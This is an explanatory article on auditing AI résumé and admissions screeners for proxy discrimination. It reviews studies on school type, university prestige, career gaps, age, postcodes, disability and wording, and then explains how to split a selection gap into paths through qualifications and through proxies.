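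Some of the smallest effects may come from differences in applicants' records rather than a preference for private schools. The regression controls for academic record only in fifths, and private-school applicants had more activities, leadership roles and awards by design, so they could still have slightly stronger records on average than other applicants in the same fifth. A swap test on the same profiles would have removed this doubt and been easy to run, since changing the school type meant changing one word.

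Higher neighbourhood income also raised the odds of admission, by 3–8% for each step up to a richer fifth of ZIP codes. Over the four steps from the poorest fifth to the richest, that compounds to 13–36%.

Direct signs of hardship had far stronger effects in the opposite direction. In the decision-only tests, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.59 to 4.15, and first-generation status multiplied them by 1.89 to 10.30. For comparison, moving up one quintile in academic record multiplied them by 2.45 to 2.94. Among the strongest fifth of applicants to the most selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of those from the poorest backgrounds, more than four times the share it admitted from the richest.

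The models therefore favoured poorer applicants overall, even though they slightly preferred private schools. Nghiem and colleagues contrast this with real admissions, which often disfavour first-generation and low-income applicants. An auditor who tested only school type would have found a small bias towards well-off applicants and wrongly concluded that they gained overall.

The profiles left out race, so the study can't measure a gap between racial groups, but Gemma's strongest decision-only figures allow a rough estimate. If group A's private-school share is 20 percentage points higher than group B's, a 4-point preference for private schools lowers group B's admission rate by 0.8 points relative to group A's. If group B's fee-waiver share is also 20 points higher than group A's, the waivers raise its relative admission rate by nearly 7 points, because a waiver raises a 30% chance of admission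 to 64%.

That offset probably wouldn't carry over to hiring. Colleges ask about family circumstances and often say they want to take hardship into account. A CV usually names a school but rarely mentions a fee waiver or whether the applicant's parents went to university. A screener with Gemma's preferences could then reward private schooling with no information about hardship to offset it. This is a guess about hiring based on four small models from 2024, and larger models may behave differently.

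The models' explanations would have been a poor guide to the effect of school type. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 60,000 explanations, and two of the researchers labelled 200 each as a check. Only 10.6% of the explanations mentioned school type, compared with 66.8% for first-generation status and 43.9% for fee waivers. When school type was given as a point for or against the applicant, public school was more often a point in favour and private school a point against. Yet in their decisions, three of the four models favoured private schools or were close to neutral. Llama may account for some of the mismatch, since its explanations tended to cover the most features and it was the only model that favoured public schools.

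### Universities in hiring

Iso and colleagues swapped universities in a hiring test in March 2025. They took 400 pairs of real job descriptions and résumés, ten for each of 40 occupations, and made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and university. Twelve models scored how well each résumé matched the job, from 1 to 10. The universities came in four categories:

- Ivy League: Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Columbia.
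- Historically Black: Howard, Spelman, Morehouse and North Carolina A&T.
- Women's colleges: Wellesley, Smith, Bryn Mawr and Mount Holyoke.
- Lesser-known: Central Arkansas, Western Carolina, Eastern Michigan and Southern Illinois.

The researchers' main conclusion was that biases tied to education were more widespread than those tied to names, meaning that they affected more occupations. The researchers used a type of regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero, and counted any remaining effect as a bias, however small. There were also more chances to find a bias for education than for sex, because three education categories were compared with the Ivy League, while only one sex category was compared with male.

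The coefficients, apparently in points on the ten-point scale, give a different impression. Iso and colleagues report them for three groups of occupations per model, or 36 comparisons for each type of college.

| Compared with the Ivy League | Favours this type of college | Favours the Ivy League | Exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historically Black colleges | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Women's colleges | 10 | 19 | 7 |

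The first row shows that not all the models reward the Ivy League. The largest coefficient in either row, 0.46 points, favours historically Black colleges. It comes from the first Llama model, which was barely better than chance at matching résumés to jobs, so it is weak evidence about any screener an employer would choose.

Most of the newer models had tiny coefficients. For GPT-4o, five of the six were zero and the other was 0.01 points in favour of women's colleges. In Llama 3.1, the share of occupations with an education bias rose to 40%, from 20% in the previous version, but no coefficient was larger than 0.035 points. These are averages over groups of occupations, so larger effects in opposite directions might partly cancel out. Even so, an employer is unlikely to reject many people over a few hundredths of a point. Mistral 7B v0.3 was an exception, with an advantage of up to 0.19 points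 for historically Black colleges.

The table of coefficients leaves out the lesser-known colleges, which would have been the most useful comparison for testing the effect of prestige. Including them would not have isolated the effect of private education, because all four are public and all four Ivy League universities are private. A preference for Harvard over Eastern Michigan could therefore reflect prestige, private status or both.

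Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to score candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, including research scientist jobs, scholarships and business loans. They varied the candidate's name and university but kept the credentials the same. Candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scored 0.30 points higher on average than candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, which is unranked in the league table the researchers used. Differences between Anglo, Latino and Arabic names were at most 0.09 points and not significant.

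MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige. To separate the two, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache added the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), which is prestigious, and Framingham State in the United States, which is unranked. Each university then matches one of the others in prestige and another in its country's level of development.

| | Developed country | Developing country |
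|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.76 | UNAM: 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.47 | Guayaquil: 7.45 |

Averaging across the rows and columns gives an effect of 0.19 points for prestige and 0.13 for country. The researchers' conclusion that prestige matters more is uncertain, because the pair that directly compares the two effects, UNAM and Framingham State, differed by 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. In the hiring scenarios alone, country had a slightly larger effect (0.19) than prestige (0.16). For a proxy audit, a preference by country matters more than one by prestige, because where someone studied is closely associated with their national origin, which American law protects.

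An average difference of 0.3 points could change many decisions or almost none, depending on the cutoff and how scores are distributed. If scores are whole numbers, it could mean that three in ten candidates get one extra point from MIT's name. That might change a large share of decisions if the cutoff is 8 and many candidates score 7 or 8, but it would change almost none if the cutoff is 5. The effect was also small compared with that of a stronger achievement. In another experiment, replacing a paper in an obscure journal with one in *Nature* raised scores by 1.94 points, nearly six times as much as replacing Guayaquil with MIT.

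The experiment used only one university in each cell of the table, so any peculiarity of Framingham State or UNAM would look like an effect of prestige or country. MIT's reputation in science may also be partly relevant to a research job. The paper dates from June 2026, but it tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which were among the strongest models available by then. The large name-swap audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* includes models from as late as April 2026, but it never varies the school within a pair. An employer using a current model can't rely on any of these studies to rule a school preference in or out, and will have to test its own screener.

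### Is the model reacting to the college or to race?

A swap test measures how much a college affects a model's answers but doesn't show why. For that reason, when Karvonen and Marks compared historically Black and mainly White colleges in their June 2025 paper, they also neutralised the direction in the models' internal activations that represents race. They used about 110 real résumés from IT workers, and the models answered yes or no under each of four instructions not to discriminate.

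The race direction is the difference between a model's average activations for White and for Black people, after some rescaling. Call it *u*, with a length of 1, and call the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it *b*. While the model reads a résumé, the edit changes every activation *v* to:

v − (position of v along u − b) × u

Suppose the White texts average 6 along the direction and the Black texts average 2, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 to 4, and does the same to one at 2.5. It leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged, so in principle the model keeps the information about the applicant's skills and experience. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit at every layer of the model.

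The table averages the results over the four instructions. Positive numbers are percentage points in favour of Black applicants or historically Black colleges.

| Model | Gap when names differ | Gap when colleges differ | College gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

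Neutralising race removed most of the gap in all four models. It should have made little difference if the gap had come from the models rating Howard's or Morehouse's teaching highly. The two models that reacted most strongly to Black names also reacted most strongly to historically Black colleges, as one would expect if both effects came from race, although four models are too few for this to be strong evidence.

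The result for Gemma 3 12B calls for caution because the edit changed more than the gap. The model's overall pass rate in this test also rose, from about 54% to 69%. The edit neutralised gender as well as race, and Morehouse is a men's college, but gender can't easily explain why the historically Black colleges' advantage shrank. Where these models had a gender bias, it mostly favoured women, so removing the inference that a Morehouse graduate was a man should have helped these colleges.

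The most useful missing check is to swap two colleges with similar racial makeup but different prestige. If the model still favored the more prestigious college after the edit, that would show the edit had removed information about race without also removing information about prestige. Karvonen and Marks also used only two colleges of each kind, so the result may not apply to historically Black colleges in general.

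Auditors can't edit a closed model's activations, because vendors don't provide access to its internals, but they can run a cruder test that needs only the screener's answers. Suppose a résumé without a name passes 6 percentage points more often when it lists Howard than when it lists Georgetown. The auditor then adds the same distinctively Black name to both versions. If the screener is responding to something about Howard itself, the advantage should stay at about 6 points. If it was using Howard to infer race, the advantage should shrink, because the name already supplies that information.

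The same method works for a private girls' school. The auditor compares it with a mixed private school, first without any indication of sex and then with "she/her" on both versions. Both tests need more applications than an ordinary swap because each compares two effects, and each effect has its own margin of error. Both tests also assume that the model correctly infers the applicant's group from the name or pronouns, which the auditor can check by prompting the model separately to guess the group.

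## Testing the effect of work history, address and wording

An auditor can replace a school's name without changing the rest of an application, but work history is harder to edit because its parts depend on each other. Someone who takes two years off has two years less experience than a classmate who kept working. Adding a break to a CV therefore changes at least two features at once, and a simple swap test won't show which one affected the screener's output.

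### Experience and former employers

One way to separate features that normally go together is to invent applicants with every combination of them. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, the January 2026 study by researchers at the freelance marketplace Malt, did this for web developers in France. It used 10,800 profiles that varied in skills, experience, daily rate, working arrangements, reputation on the platform, education, former employer and name. The researchers paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the chance of hiring from 0 to 10.

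Because the features vary independently, each feature's effect is the difference between the average scores with and without it. Adding a fixed number of points for each feature explains 90% of the variation in the model's scores. The table gives some of these point values, measured against a strong profile that matches the project.

| Difference from the strong profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
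| 1 year of experience when the project asks for 5 | −2.25 |
| No past projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those requested | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree, not a master's | −0.06 |
| Past work in a different industry | −0.05 |
| Past work at a small company, not a large one | −0.04 |
| Female or Arabic name | Under 0.01, not significant |

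A preference for large or famous employers could disadvantage a group that those employers have turned away in the past. Kline, Rose and Walters found that large American companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names less often, so a bonus for having worked at one could extend that discrimination to later hiring decisions. But a bonus of 0.04 points would rarely change who gets hired, because scores typically vary by 1.3 points around their average.

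This result conflicts less than it seems to with the studies that found an effect of university prestige. The Malt researchers varied the level of the degree (bachelor's or master's) rather than the prestige of the university, and company size is only a rough measure of prestige. Education, employers and names also accounted for a larger share of the total weight when the model ranked three profiles at a time, perhaps because they helped it choose between otherwise similar people. In a second test, on writers of search-engine content, women scored significantly lower on average. An employer therefore can't assume that the same model would ignore these features in another format or occupation.

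The study doesn't measure the effect of short tenure, because it varied total experience but not how long each job lasted. To test tenure, an auditor could give both versions of a résumé six years of similar work, with three employers in one version and one in the other. Young applicants tend to have shorter jobs because they have had less time to stay in one. Whether short tenure also correlates with sex, race or disability probably depends on the occupation, so the auditor should first count short jobs by group in the employer's own applications.

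### Career gaps

Career gaps are more common among mothers. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a study of human employers, notes that earnings often fall after motherhood, partly because mothers reduce their hours or leave full-time work. Other carers may have gaps for similar reasons, and disabled people may have them because of illness or treatment. An auditor should also check for these patterns in the applicant pool.

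A career gap can also hurt an applicant before a screener reads the application. *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (2025) reports that freelance platforms make mothers less visible to clients after a caregiving break, which limits their access to projects. In the Malt study, having no past projects or ratings lowered a freelancer's score by 1.2 points. A mother who returns with fewer projects or ratings could therefore score lower even if the model ignores the break.

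For someone who has either worked or been out of work since graduating, years since graduation equal years worked plus years out of work, so an auditor can't change only one of the three. The best an auditor can do is add the gap in two ways, as in this example for a job that asks for five years' experience in 2026.

| Version | Graduated | Years worked | Years out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 2014 | 12 | 0 |
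| Gap, less experience | 2014 | 10 | 2 |
| Gap, earlier graduation | 2012 | 12 | 2 |

If both gap versions pass less often than the first, the gap is the most likely cause, although the model could also be marking one down for less experience and the other for age. Choosing applicants who comfortably exceed the required experience helps. Gemini 2.0 Flash penalised too little experience heavily but gave only 0.07 points for having more than the project required, so two years more or less would probably have little effect on a similar model's scores.

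The auditor can then keep the dates fixed and change the reason for the gap, for example from travel to parental leave, caring for a relative or recovery from illness. Experience and age are the same in every version, so a lower pass rate for parental leave must come from the stated reason.

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on 334 résumés from IT, teaching and construction. The researchers added a sentence to some résumés saying that the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave to care for two children, then asked the models whether each résumé suited a given job category. Claude accepted significantly fewer suitable résumés from women when they included the sentence. GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard showed no significant difference on this measure, though the sentence did significantly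 affect how often GPT-3.5 correctly rejected résumés from other fields.

The sentence reveals that the applicant is a parent as well as currently out of work, so the penalty may be for the gap, for parenthood or for both. Claude was also much less accurate at the basic task, at 68% against about 94% for the other two models. When each model first summarised the résumés and then judged its own summaries, the maternity penalty was no longer significant, even though many summaries still mentioned the leave. An auditor should therefore test the employer's whole process, including any summarising step.

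In an early test, ChatGPT ranked both mothers and fathers lower in every occupation if they had a parental-leave gap, according to Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*. Even if the penalty is the same for mothers and fathers, it lowers women's selection rate more than men's, because more women have such a gap. If 25% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants had one, and it lowered their selection rate by 10 points, the overall rate for women would be 2 points lower than for men.

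These tests are too old to describe current models, and there seems to be no direct repeat of them. The closest newer study, *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had ten models rate how far they agreed with statements on workplace topics in 12 languages, including whether candidates with employment gaps are as capable as others. It also reversed each statement, so that a tendency to agree with everything would not look like a view. All ten models leaned towards the view that candidates with gaps are equally capable. That is encouraging, but the study didn't have the models score CVs, and a model can express this opinion and still give a CV with a gap a lower score.

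### Graduation year and total experience

Someone who graduated from university in 1995 is probably over 50, so a graduation year reveals age almost directly. Total experience is also associated with age, but it is much easier for an employer to defend as a job requirement.

Evidence on how models treat older applicants is mixed. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024 and then score them from 1 to 100. With occupation and name held constant, older applicants scored higher, by about 0.04 points per year of age, or 0.8 points over 20 years. The benefit of age was larger for men, and older men scored highest.

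*Monocultural Biases* found the opposite. After post-training, its models shut out older applicants more often than younger ones. The studies' designs may explain part of the difference. *Monocultural Biases* signalled age by changing the graduation date, while Guilbeault and colleagues' older applicants also tended to have more experience, which may have raised their scores. If so, a model could reward experience and still penalise age.

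When ChatGPT wrote the résumés, it also made applicants with women's names on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 years' less experience. Guilbeault and colleagues note that American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. An auditor who uses a model to write test résumés should therefore have it write the work history without a name, then add the name.

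To isolate age, an auditor can list only the last ten years of jobs in both versions of a résumé and change the graduation year, for example from 2014 to 1994. Both versions then show the same jobs, and the older applicant's missing early jobs look like ordinary editing rather than unemployment. The model might still assume that the older applicant has more experience, which would partly hide any age penalty. A second test can include the full work history, since many real applicants send one.

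### Postcodes and ZIP codes

Where Americans live is closely tied to race, but the strength of the link varies by city, so the auditor should look up the racial makeup of the postcodes in the employer's recruitment area.

Changing a postcode can also change the commute and the applicant's apparent wealth. The clearest test uses four areas with similar commutes: a richer and a poorer one where most residents are white, and a richer and a poorer one where most are Black. If the screener favours each mostly white area over the mostly Black area of similar wealth, income is unlikely to explain the difference. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache used the same two-by-two design to separate the effect of a university's prestige from that of its country.

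Hiring audits that isolate the postcode are hard to find. Arcuschin and colleagues found that an address in the job's city gave applicants a large advantage over one in a distant country, but this probably has more to do with relocation than race. In the college admissions study by Nghiem and colleagues, living in a richer neighbourhood slightly raised an applicant's odds of admission.

The closest design comes from lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (November 2026) gives models real American mortgage applications and changes the description of the neighbourhood's racial makeup while keeping the applicant's finances the same. The prompt never states the applicant's race. But a CV gives only a postcode, so a screener would have to know or guess who lives there. An auditor can check whether it does by separately asking the model to describe the area. The study also compares the models' reasons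 for refusing a loan with the standard codes that real lenders recorded, and a similar comparison would be useful for screeners that explain their rejections.

### Disability-related awards

Most people who win a scholarship for deaf students are deaf, so listing a disability-related award comes close to stating the disability. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of nearly all the field experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that employers discriminated against disabled candidates at least as severely as they discriminated by ethnicity.

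*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with the CV of a computer science graduate student. The researchers made six enhanced versions of the CV by adding a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation, all related to a disability. GPT-4 ranked each version against the original ten times for a research job. The researchers repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 instructed to value inclusion and avoid ableist bias.

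| Disability mentioned | Enhanced CV ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first by customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The enhanced CV had everything in the original plus four achievements, so an unbiased model should have ranked it first nearly every time. In separate checks, GPT-4 didn't penalise extra awards unrelated to disability. The bias in this case is therefore hard to dispute, but the test used only one CV and one job. Ten trials are also too few to say much about which disability is penalised most, and forced rankings don't show how much a CV's score would drop.

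Another possible cause is that GPT-4 marks down diversity work in general. Its explanations mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion 290 times for the enhanced CVs and 113 times for the original, and sometimes treated this work as a distraction from research. To separate the two possible causes, an auditor could add a third version of the CV with similar awards from, say, a women's engineering society. If that version also falls in the rankings, a general penalty for diversity work becomes more likely.

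Newer studies find related harms but don't repeat the awards test. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), Llama 3.2, Mistral and GPT-4o-mini all chose candidates who reported having no disability more often than equally qualified candidates who reported one. Declining to answer didn't reliably help, since GPT-4o-mini chose candidates who did so even less often than those who disclosed a disability. *ABLEIST* (2025) tested six models on 2,820 hiring scenarios and found more harmful content, such as tokenism, about disabled candidates, but it measured what the models wrote rather than whom they selected. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* also found a penalty for disabled candidates. Because these studies agree, disability is a higher priority for testing than race or sex, where the direction of bias has varied much more.

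### Gender-coded wording

The November 2026 study by Keita and colleagues is the largest test of wording here, and it also shows the effect of changing several clues together. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions have the same work history, education and skills, but differ in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The choice of words has some basis in real hiring, since earlier research found that letters of recommendation describe women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones.

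Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The difference is modest. The estimates weren't for a particular vacancy, so they don't show how many women a screener would reject.

A follow-up with 300 of the résumés separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the descriptive words. It paired men's names with the female-coded wording and women's names with the male-coded wording. The table gives the results for the ordinary recruiter as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions.

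| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded words | Combined difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

When the models acted as senior experts, the male-coded words still raised the estimate in all four, but the name, title and pronouns raised it only in Llama.

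Changing the clues together is a realistic test because real applications contain many clues at once. It can detect a combined effect that a name swap would miss, but it is a poor way to find the cause. An employer using GPT-4o-mini might see the combined difference, hide names and pronouns, and find that the difference hadn't shrunk. With DeepSeek, hiding them would remove more than half of the difference.

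The racial comparisons have the same problem. Each group's versions included their own affiliations, so a difference between groups could come from the affiliations. When tested on whether they recognised the intended group, models identified Asian, Black, Hispanic and Arab versions almost every time, but White versions only 8% of the time. A low score for a White version is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats applicants it recognises as White.

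Wording can signal a candidate's duties as well as their sex. "Technical lead" and "people manager" can describe different jobs, and an employer may have good reason to prefer one. A better test would keep the duties the same and change only the tone, for example from "led a team of six" to "supported a team of six as its manager".

The auditor also needs to control for the effect of rewriting itself. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that rewriting a résumé without changing the applicant's competence reversed a large share of decisions, even in the models best at recognising stronger candidates. The auditor should compare the gender-coded rewrite with a neutral one of similar length. If both change decisions equally often, and in both directions, the screener is unstable but not necessarily biased against women.

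### Dialect

Dialect can reveal race even when an application contains no name. A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who used African American English. Training on human feedback masked the models' overt racism but left their prejudice against the dialect in place.

A penalty for dialect matters most for cover letters, written answers and chatbot interviews, since CVs contain few full sentences. Keita and colleagues' own experiment varies descriptive words instead of dialect. An employer shouldn't assume that current models have the same bias or that developers have fixed it.

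In a swap test, both versions of an answer should make the same points, one in African American English and one in standard English. A third version, in informal English with no strong link to race, would help separate the effect of dialect from that of tone. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two models favoured a formal tone in loan applications, so without the third version, what looks like a penalty for dialect could partly be a penalty for informality.

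### What an effect of work history proves

An employer will struggle to justify a decision that changes with an applicant's name, but a screener needs to consider work history to assess applicants well. The largest penalty in the Malt study was for having one year of experience on a project that asked for five. It was more than 50 times the size of the bonus for having worked at a large company. The penalty is much easier to justify than the bonus, but it could do far more harm to a group with less experience.

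A job title or a year of practice, unlike a school's name, may be the best evidence of skill in an application. An auditor should therefore expect work history to affect decisions, and can't treat a significant effect as proof of proxy discrimination. *PopResume* makes the same distinction for gaps between groups, which the law may permit when they arise through qualifications the job requires.

Career gaps are the hardest case because the same break can matter in one job and not in another. Two years away might leave a security analyst unfamiliar with current attacks but make little difference to a proofreader. If such a gap lowers a screener's pass rate by 5 points for both jobs, the auditor will need evidence about the jobs, as well as the swap tests, to judge whether each drop is justified.

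## Separating qualifications from proxies

By this stage an auditor knows the gap between the groups' selection rates and how much each feature affects the screener's decisions. These results don't show how much of the gap comes from qualifications and how much from proxies such as school type.

Take a hypothetical screener for the trainee analyst job, where the key requirement is a top grade in mathematics. It passes 10% of applicants who have neither the grade nor a private education. The grade adds 40 percentage points to an applicant's chance of passing, and a private school adds 20. Half of group A has the grade, compared with 40% of group B, and 30% of group A went to private school, compared with 10% of group B. The selection rates are:

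Group A: 10 + (0.5 × 40) + (0.3 × 20) = 36%

Group B: 10 + (0.4 × 40) + (0.1 × 20) = 28%

The raw gap is 8 points, but some of it reflects better grades. In a swap test, the same applicant gains 20 points when only the school changes.

To split the gap, the auditor applies the group gap formula to each feature separately. Grades contribute 0.10 × 40, or 4 points, and schools contribute 0.20 × 20, also 4 points, so each accounts for half of the gap. Grades affect an individual decision twice as much as private schooling does, but the groups differ twice as much in private schooling. If the screener stopped rewarding private schools, the rates would be 30% and 26%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.78 to 0.87, and the remaining gap would come entirely from grades.

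### The two paths

Researchers draw this as a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. One path runs from the applicant's group to qualifications and then to the score. Another runs from the group to proxies, such as school type, and then to the score. A third runs directly from the group to the score and represents a screener reacting to group membership itself. The arrow from group to school represents everything that makes attendance differ between groups, such as family wealth, so it doesn't imply that race itself makes anyone attend a private school.

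*Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) defines discrimination as an effect that travels along particular paths in such a diagram. To measure one path, the auditor imagines changing only what travels along it. Let R(g, q, p) be the average result when the screener responds to applicants as members of group g, and they have the qualifications of group q and the proxies of group p. The result can be a score or a pass rate. Then:

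total effect = R(A, A, A) − R(B, B, B)

direct effect = R(A, B, B) − R(B, B, B)

qualification path = average of R(A, A, B) − R(A, B, B) and R(A, A, A) − R(A, B, A)

proxy path = average of R(A, B, A) − R(A, B, B) and R(A, A, A) − R(A, A, B)

The qualification path is how much group B's result would change if its members had group A's qualifications but kept their own schools. The proxy path is how much it would change if they had group A's schools but kept their own qualifications. The auditor can change either qualifications or schools first, so each definition averages the calculations for the two orders. The direct effect and the two paths add up to the total effect.

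In the analyst example, giving group B group A's grades raises group B's selection rate from 28% to 32%, and also giving it group A's schools raises the rate to 36%. The order makes no difference because each feature adds the same number of points whether or not the applicant has the other.

The total effect can differ from the raw gap. If the men who apply are older than the women, some of the gap may be due to age, so the auditor compares men and women with the same mix of ages.

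### When the order matters

The split is less clear if the screener rewards a combination of features. Suppose it passes 70% of applicants who have both the top grade and a private education, and 10% of everyone else. If grades and schools are unrelated within each group, 15% of group A and 4% of group B have both. The screener then passes 19% of group A and 12.4% of group B, a gap of 6.6 percentage points.

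| Which feature changes first | Points through grades | Points through schools |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Schools | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Average of the two | 1.2 | 5.4 |

Better grades do little for group B when few of its members have the private education that makes the grades count. Once they have group A's schools, the same improvement has three times the effect. Neither order is more correct, so an auditor should report both results as well as the average. Measuring each change separately from group B's starting point and adding the two doesn't work either, because 0.6 and 4.8 make 5.4 points, which is less than the total. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also warns that effects along separate paths needn't add up to the total.

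### When private schooling raises qualifications

A different problem arises if private schools help their pupils get better grades. Suppose that, in the original example, 85% of private-school applicants and 35% of state-school applicants in both groups have the top grade. Then 50% of group A and 40% of group B still have the top grade, and the selection rates are still 36% and 28%. But the groups' grades now differ only because a larger share of group A went to private school.

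Four of the 8 points therefore run from group to school to grade to decision. Researchers disagree about whether to count these points as a proxy effect. The formulas in *PopResume* count any path through a proxy as a proxy effect, which would make the whole gap a proxy effect. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) treats a path as justifiable if it includes at least one variable that legitimately explains the decision, which would leave the split at 4 and 4.

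The second rule fits a screener audit better, as long as the job needs the mathematics, because an applicant who has learned it can use it at work wherever they learned it. The first rule is more useful for studying how unequal schooling affects careers.

An auditor who compares grades within each type of school can detect the pattern, but not necessarily its cause. Private schools might teach mathematics better, or they might admit children who were already good at it. Those explanations imply different causal diagrams. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* concludes that if the data can't identify an effect along a path, nobody can remove that effect without further assumptions.

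### PopResume's 60,884 résumés

Most résumé audits, including the one by Keita and colleagues, can't measure the qualification path because they compare otherwise identical applicants. Yu, Park and Moon built *PopResume*, published in March 2026, to preserve the real differences in qualifications between groups.

The researchers started with American census survey data from 2023 on employed people aged 18 to 44, which gave each person's sex, race, age, state and level of education. They used a model trained on a long-running household survey to generate plausible years of experience. They drew first names from records for each sex and age, and surnames from census figures for each race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and made-up job duties.

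The study produced 60,884 résumés in five occupations: 17,632 for nurses, 16,188 for schoolteachers, 13,370 for software developers, 7,784 for accountants and auditors, and 5,910 for construction labourers. It treated education level and years of experience as qualifications, and names and states as proxies. Because the schools were fictional and the study didn't vary their type, its results don't measure a preference for private schools.

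Four language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored the text résumés from 0 to 100. Four models that can read images (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. With four models per format, three formats, five occupations and two characteristics (sex and race), there were 120 test cases.

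The path effects depend on averages for imaginary applicants, such as men with women's qualifications and men's names. The researchers estimated them as follows:

1. They divided the résumés into five parts and trained statistical models on four of them. Some of these models predicted the screener's score from an applicant's details, and others predicted the applicant's group.
2. On the fifth part, they used the predicted scores to estimate the average for the imaginary applicants. They used the group predictions to give more weight to real applicants who resembled the imaginary ones, then corrected the estimate using those applicants' actual scores.
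3. They repeated this for each part and averaged the results.

This method is called doubly robust because a good model of either kind can make up for a poor one of the other. The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so if each were off by about 10%, the result would be off by something like 1%. The researchers repeated the estimate on 500 random resamples of the data to get 95% confidence intervals.

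### The five patterns

Yu and colleagues describe five patterns, some of which overlap:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé doesn't state the characteristic | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, with no significant total | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

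An audit of average scores can miss opposing effects that cancel out. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, men gained 1.63 points over women through qualifications (more experience or education) but lost 0.78 through proxies and 0.88 through the direct effect of gender. The net difference was 0.03 points in favour of women, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The count of six understates how common cancellation is, because it includes only cases where the direct effect opposes the combined effect of qualifications and proxies. In seven more cases, the qualification and proxy paths are both significant and point in opposite directions, but the total is not significant. When GPT-4o-mini screened accountants, for example, white applicants gained 1.22 points through qualifications and lost 1.12 through proxies.

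Some of the other splits are harder to believe. The table shows five results for sex from text résumés, measured as points in favour of men. An asterisk marks a result that isn't statistically significant.

| Model and occupation | Total | Qualifications | Proxies | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03* | +1.63 | −0.78 | −0.88 |
| Llama 3.1, software developers | +1.19 | +2.76 | −1.46 | −0.11* |
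| Llama 3.1, schoolteachers | +0.98 | +0.83 | +0.05* | +0.09* |
| Gemini, accountants | +1.08 | +2.03 | −6.21 | +5.25 |
| Mistral, construction labourers | +0.24* | +0.24* | +2.43 | −2.43 |

In the last row, the proxy and direct effects cancel almost exactly. The estimation method is a more likely explanation than coincidence, though it could be a coincidence. The model can infer sex only from the words in a text résumé, mainly the first name. The researchers assigned names to the proxy path, but to keep the estimates stable, they sorted first names into broad categories, such as male-typical, female-typical and neutral. Any effect of a name that these categories don't capture can end up in the direct effect.

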